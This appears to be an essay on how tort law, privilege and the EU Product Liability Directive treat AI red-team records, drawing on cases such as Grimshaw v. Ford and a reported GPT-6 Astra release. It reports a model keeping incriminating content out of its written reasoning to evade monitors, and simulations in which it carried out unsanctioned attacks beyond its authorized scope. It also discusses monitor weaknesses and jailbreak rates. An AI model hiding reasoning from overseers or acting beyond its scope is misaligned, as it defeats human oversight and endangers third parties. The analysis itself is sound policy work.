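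A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who had sued. The lawsuit was foreseeable, but the bank couldn't show that the report would have been substantially different if it hadn't expected to be sued, because it would have needed to find out how the hacker got in anyway.

The retailer Target had done better in 2015, after its own data breach. It had one team investigate for ordinary business purposes and another work for its lawyers, and a federal judge in Minnesota protected most of the second team's work from disclosure.

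The records of a red team that works before a launch are even harder to protect from disclosure than the Mandiant report. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a sailor who had hurt himself on a ship asked for the minutes of its safety committee. The company claimed a privilege for "self-critical analysis", arguing that people would be less frank if others could read their criticism. The federal appeals court for the western states refused to protect routine safety reviews conducted before an accident, because companies have many reasons to conduct them even without the privilege, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. A California state appeals court rejected the same privilege in 1996 because only the legislature can create new privileges in that state.

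Many lawyers now advise developers to do their most sensitive red-teaming "under counsel". Outside lawyers hire the testers and state the legal question the test should help answer. The testers report to the lawyers, who restrict access to the results. Developers run routine tests separately, on the assumption that a plaintiff will one day read the results.

This can work for a narrow question, such as how exposed the company is after a particular incident, but it is much less likely to work for a test used to decide whether to launch a model. A developer whose own framework commits it to red-teaming before each release can hardly claim that it tested the model only because of a lawsuit. A new contract with the same testers for the same work would look a lot like Capital One's.

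The developer also wants to use the results, and privilege makes that harder. If it shows a privileged report to an outside reviewer or a regulator, it may lose the protection. It can't quote the favorable results in its defense and withhold the rest. The more it insists that the test was for its lawyers, the harder it is to present the log as a routine business record or as proof of ordinary care. For most red-team records, it is better to keep the tests and repairs outside the privilege and claim privilege only for the lawyers' advice about them.

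Privilege can also make the product less safe if the engineers who have to fix a fault aren't allowed to read the report. Fear of creating evidence may also discourage a company from looking for faults.

### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Like strict liability in the United States, it doesn't require the injured person to prove carelessness.

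It is narrower in some ways. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for their work. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, so people with claims like those of the ChatGPT plaintiffs could sue. The confectioner lost only money, so he would have no claim.

The European disclosure rules are also narrower than American discovery. A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider trade secrets. A European lawyer who asked for every test the developer had run would probably get much less than an American lawyer making the same request.

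But if the developer doesn't disclose what the court has ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. American judges can impose a similar penalty, but usually only for serious misconduct. The EU presumption also arises in other situations:

- *Safety rules.* The product broke a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of damage. A claimant might argue that the AI Act's duty of adversarial testing is such a requirement, but courts haven't settled this.
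- *An obvious malfunction.* The product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use and caused the damage.
- *Technical complexity.* The case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The developer can rebut the presumption in each case, and a complete test record may be its best way to do so. The claimant must also show that the defect caused the damage, though a court will presume causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

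A developer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has abolished this defense. The defense would fail for C's attack, because Finding 7 records that C discovered the weakness before launch. A red-team test that found nothing wouldn't establish the defense, because it doesn't depend on how hard a particular company looked.

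The criminal's involvement also does not reduce the developer's liability to the injured person, because the directive keeps that liability the same when a third party's act and a defect in the product together caused the damage. The dispute in the patient's case would therefore be mainly about whether a model that someone could jailbreak this way was defective. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the directive leaves national courts to decide how many hours of expert attack a model should withstand.

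## Deploying a model after a dangerous capability has been recorded

A developer can responsibly release a model that has done something dangerous in a test, if the safeguards are good enough. But the test record is proof that the developer knew of the danger. Staff who fear creating such proof may be less willing to test, or to write down what they find. The record can also help a criminal who gets hold of it.

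### What Ford knew about the Pinto

The best-known American case about a company's own safety tests involves a small car, the Ford Pinto. In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour, setting it on fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured.

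In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal described Ford's records of crash tests it ran on Pintos before selling them, partly to see whether they would meet a proposed federal standard of 20 miles per hour. Fuel tanks ruptured and leaked at 21 miles per hour. Ford also tested modified cars and found several changes that worked. Single changes would have cost $1.80 to $9.95 per car, and a $15.30 package would have made the tank safe in a crash like the one in the case. Engineers passed the crash results to the executives who approved production, and Ford sold the car without the changes.

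The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The $125 million award became famous, but Ford had to pay only $3.5 million of it (Horvitz & Levy, *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages*, 2010), because the trial judge made Grimshaw choose between the lower sum and a new trial.

A more serious mistake in the popular version of the story is the claim that Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than repairing the Pinto. The law professor Gary Schwartz examined this claim in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the famous memo for the federal regulator, about a proposed rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. The memo covered cars across the industry and used the regulator's value of $200,000 per life. Schwartz still accepted that Ford had known of cheap ways to make the tank safer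 and had decided against them.

The court's account of what managers knew relies on the crash tests, other internal reports, and the testimony of Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash-testing program. Copp said that top management went ahead to save money. An appeals court has to resolve conflicts in the evidence in favor of the side that won, so the account isn't a neutral history.

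Ford's mistake was selling the car after prototypes failed its tests, not running the tests. According to the court, car engineers normally redesigned and retested a prototype that had failed. A developer that repairs a safeguard and tests it again is in a much better position. But Ford's engineers could add a part and crash another car to see whether it worked, while an AI developer that blocks one jailbreak often can't show that the next one will fail. A jury would have to decide whether it was reasonable to launch with a repair known to be partial. The plaintiff would also find it harder to win punitive damages than Grimshaw did, because California raised the standard of proof for them in 1987.

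### Why a company might prefer not to know

The blog post *The 6D effect* describes how one written warning can change a company's behavior. The name stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". If an employee emails a manager that a product is dangerous and the product later hurts someone, the victim's lawyer can obtain the email in discovery and use it to prove that the company knew. This makes the company more likely to lose the lawsuit, so it has a reason to act on the warning as soon as it arrives.

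A company that understands this can also tell its staff not to write such emails. The post quotes advice to companies on avoiding "bad documents" and urges employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing.

The post's evidence is thin, since only one of its three examples, *Grimshaw*, clearly supports the argument. Another is the settlement over the Grenfell Tower fire in London, but we can't tell from a settlement which evidence persuaded the companies to pay. The third is *Hardwick v. 3M*, a suit over industrial chemicals in people's blood. A federal appeals court ordered that case dismissed in 2023 because the plaintiff couldn't show which companies had made the chemicals in his blood, though the post says it ended in a ruling against the company. Proof that a company knew of a danger does little for a plaintiff who can't also prove that the company caused the harm.

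A warning does not always make a company careful, either. OpenAI executives who reportedly received emails about weak security replied that testing had to move as fast as possible.

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane makes a similar argument about testing. Courts often hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. AI systems fail in ways that people don't, so common sense is a poor guide to what they will do. Careful testing can reveal the danger, and the developer is best placed to do it. But each test makes more harm foreseeable, so the developer can be held responsible for more and therefore has the least incentive to test.

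A developer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a jailbreak, since OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. The claim is stronger for a self-driving car's strange mistake. A red team mainly adds knowledge of how hard these jailbreaks are to find and how much they help an attacker.

Ignorance is also a risky defense. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products in proportion to the danger. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated *willful blindness* as equivalent to knowledge. A person is willfully blind, under the court's definition, if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.

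Whether a developer saves money by not testing depends largely on the cost of repairs. Suppose a model has a weakness with a 4% chance of causing a $200 million loss. If the developer never tested, the victims have a 50% chance of winning in court. If it tests and repairs the weakness, the chance of the loss falls to 1%, but the record raises the victims' chance of winning to 60%. If it finds the weakness and does nothing, the victims have a 90% chance of winning, and if they win, the jury adds $200 million in punitive damages.

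| Choice | Calculation | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 4% × 50% × $200 million | $4 million |
| Test and repair | 1% × 60% × $200 million | $1.2 million, plus the cost of testing and repair |
| Test and do nothing | 4% × 90% × $400 million | $14.4 million, plus the cost of testing |

Testing and repair save the developer money only if they cost less than $2.8 million. If they cost $5 million, the developer is financially better off not testing, even though the repair would reduce the public's expected losses by $6 million.

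Courts could change this by being harder on developers that don't test. If victims won 90% of cases against them, ignorance would cost $7.2 million, and it would be worth spending up to $6 million on testing and repair. Rane proposes a similar approach, in which courts would presume that AI should not be used where its decisions could well harm people. A developer could rebut this presumption with independent tests that cover the model's real uses, and with data and code that others can check.

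The case in the last row of the table gives a manager at the company a good reason to cancel the test if they doubt that anyone will pay for repairs. The developer should therefore set aside money and time for repairs before the testers start.

### Keeping the record away from attackers

Publishing all the data, as Rane suggests, would be a mistake when the data include a working attack. OpenAI sensibly handles its cyber and biological findings differently.

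During tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers. It published how long the attacks took and whether they succeeded, but withheld the product names, detailed configurations and methods because some systems may still be unpatched. This kind of secrecy can end once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and users have had time to install the updates.

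To test its biology safeguards, OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It showed them to selected outsiders for comment but hasn't published them. A pathogen can't be patched like a software flaw, so records like these may have to stay unpublished indefinitely.

A lawsuit can disrupt these arrangements, because a judge may not agree to seal everything the lawyers file. Keeping the attack out of the court file is safer. The two sides can sign a *stipulation*, a written agreement about facts, for example that the attack worked on 17 of 20 requests. The jury then doesn't need to see what the tester typed. If they dispute the number, the two sides' experts can examine the attack on an offline computer and file only their conclusions.

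### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. The company released Astra two days later.

OpenAI had started work on the safeguards earlier. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened the safeguards. Still, outsiders had only two days between the announcement and the launch to question the decision.

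The rating was partly a matter of judgement. In OpenAI's own tests, experts supervised Astra but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

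An outside tester's results were less clear. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated "hard" in a set based on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for the lower rating, but it cautiously chose the higher one, which required stronger safeguards.

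Besides training Astra to refuse, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the answer while another check decides whether to block it.

OpenAI also reserved the most advanced cyber work for vetted users, under a program called Daybreak Blue. When asked for a working demonstration that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. For some tasks, therefore, an attacker who steals a vetted user's account doesn't need a jailbreak. OpenAI lists stolen accounts among the threats it considers and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

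OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges several weaknesses in its monitoring of Astra. The model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. Monitoring for unauthorized actions runs while the model works, so harm can happen before the system steps in. For some requests sent by customers' software, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

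### What the Zero Energy result means for customers

The UK institute's December report on its Zero Energy network strengthened the evidence that these models are dangerous. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold out for much longer.

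Twelve successes in twelve runs give 95% confidence that the success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain if any run stopped early because the model was doing badly.

A typical run is more informative than the fastest one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, both sums that many criminals could afford.

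The AI Security Institute ran these tests with the cyber safeguards off, so they show what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the model, not how far an ordinary customer would get. OpenAI can no longer argue that the models are unable to carry out such an attack, so its case for releasing them depends heavily on the safeguards. Evidence that the safeguards work has to come from other tests, such as the attacks on Astra by private red teams and automated programs.

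The result also doesn't show that the models could take over any real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no active defenders. It was small and had no cloud services, unlike most company networks today, and the institute had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. The setup error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones.

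Other limits of the test could make the models look weaker than they are. The models worked without human help, and the institute says that human guidance, a better harness or a larger budget could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The institute said the results support the Critical rating for both models. In a lawsuit, this would add little to the evidence of what OpenAI knew, since the company had already published the ratings. A plaintiff would probably ask what OpenAI did after each new warning. On September 28, for example, AISI reported that in another set of simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than OpenAI's earlier models. At launch, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and said it was better at staying within its authorized scope. When a finding conflicts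 with part of the case for release, the developer should review the decision and record the outcome.

### What a release memo should contain

The full test record and safety case may run to hundreds of pages. Whoever approves the launch should also sign a short memo that explains the decision. Here is one for an invented model:

> On October 5, with its safeguards off, version 3.1 took over a test network in nine runs out of ten, at about $300 a run. Customers will get it only with the cyber filter and account bans on. Ten outside testers attacked that configuration for up to 40 hours each, and one found a universal jailbreak after 31 hours. We blocked it on October 20, and three new testers then found nothing in 120 hours. That result is still compatible with one jailbreak every 40 hours, so we expect somebody to find one soon after launch. We accept this risk because our monitors, which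 caught 17 of 20 planted attacks, should detect a jailbreak's use within a day. The leader of the outside team says that a day is too long, because the model can finish an attack in hours. We have limited new accounts to $50 of usage a day for the first month, but she replies that an attacker could still fund a $300 run in a day by using six accounts. J. Marsh, chief operating officer, approved the release on November 2 after reading the test record and her objection. The duty officer will switch off all cyber functions within two hours if two testers reproduce a new universal jailbreak, or if the monitors catch fewer than 16 of 20 planted attacks in a weekly drill. Only J. Marsh can switch them on again, and must give reasons in writing.

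A plaintiff's lawyer would quote the sentence in the company's memo that says it expects a jailbreak. Leaving that sentence out wouldn't help much, because the company could foresee a jailbreak whether or not it said so. The memo would also no longer explain why the company thought the risk acceptable.

The dissent raises a doubt that the company hasn't fully answered. Six accounts at $50 a day would pay for one typical attack, so the limit may not work. J. Marsh might still be right to approve the release, but nobody can later claim the problem was overlooked. If the company links accounts belonging to the same person, the memo should include an assessment of how well that works.

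Staff should be able to observe the trigger for withdrawing a model, and the person on duty must be able to act on it without calling a meeting. Withdrawal works only if the model runs solely on the developer's own computers. If customers can download the model, the developer can't take it back and therefore needs much stronger safety evidence before releasing it.

OpenAI's public documents on Astra describe the finding, the safeguards and many of the remaining risks in more detail than this memo does, but they give much less information about the decision to deploy. OpenAI says that an internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI does not name a decision-maker in that statement or mention any dissent or conditions for withdrawal. The internal report may cover these, and some of it has to stay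 secret, but publishing a name and a list of conditions would seldom help an attacker.

### Should the law protect safety records?

Existing privilege rules protect few red-team records. Lawmakers could protect more of them, reward companies that disclose their findings, or require disclosure.

US patient-safety law is one possible template for keeping some AI safety records out of lawsuits. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analyses of medical errors to an approved patient safety organization. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain these documents or use them in court, but they can still get the patient's medical records. An AI law could similarly protect engineers' discussions of why a safeguard failed, while leaving the logs, model versions and test results open to discovery.

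Such a privilege might make engineers more candid, but it would deprive plaintiffs of more evidence than the medical version does. A patient's records often show what went wrong. In a case about a jailbreak, the most important question may be how the developer responded to a warning, and the evidence may be in the discussions that the law would protect. Developers would also be tempted to send every awkward document through the protected channel. Hospitals and patients have fought in court for years over which documents the medical privilege covers.

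Another option is a safe harbour for developers that disclose their findings, separate from the one for researchers described earlier. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a policy of this kind. A company can avoid most of the penalty for a violation if it discovers the violation itself, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm.

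An AI law could protect developers from punitive damages if they promptly reported a dangerous finding to a regulator, repaired the safeguard and let outsiders test the repair. Victims could still claim compensation. In the earlier example, a careful developer would still expect to pay $1.2 million, but it would no longer risk a jury treating a failed but honest repair as if the company had done nothing. The outside test is essential because a developer could otherwise qualify for the protection with a token repair.

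The AI laws in California and New York mainly require reports of incidents. A rule modeled on US consumer product law could also require developers to report a red team's finding before anyone is hurt. Under that law, manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if they get information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. The rules also treat a company as knowing what it would have learned by taking reasonable care, so it can't avoid the duty by refusing to look.

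A reporting rule would need a high threshold, or regulators would receive thousands of reports about minor jailbreaks. It could apply to universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous domains and to models that reach a capability level such as "Critical". The reports should leave out the attacks, since a government database of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves.

A reporting duty alone could make the foreseeability paradox worse, because a developer that never tests has nothing to report. Combined with a duty to test, it is probably the best of these options, since developers could no longer save money by staying ignorant. A safe harbour would be a useful addition. A broad privilege would be harder to justify, because it would let developers withhold a tester's unanswered warning from people the model later harmed.
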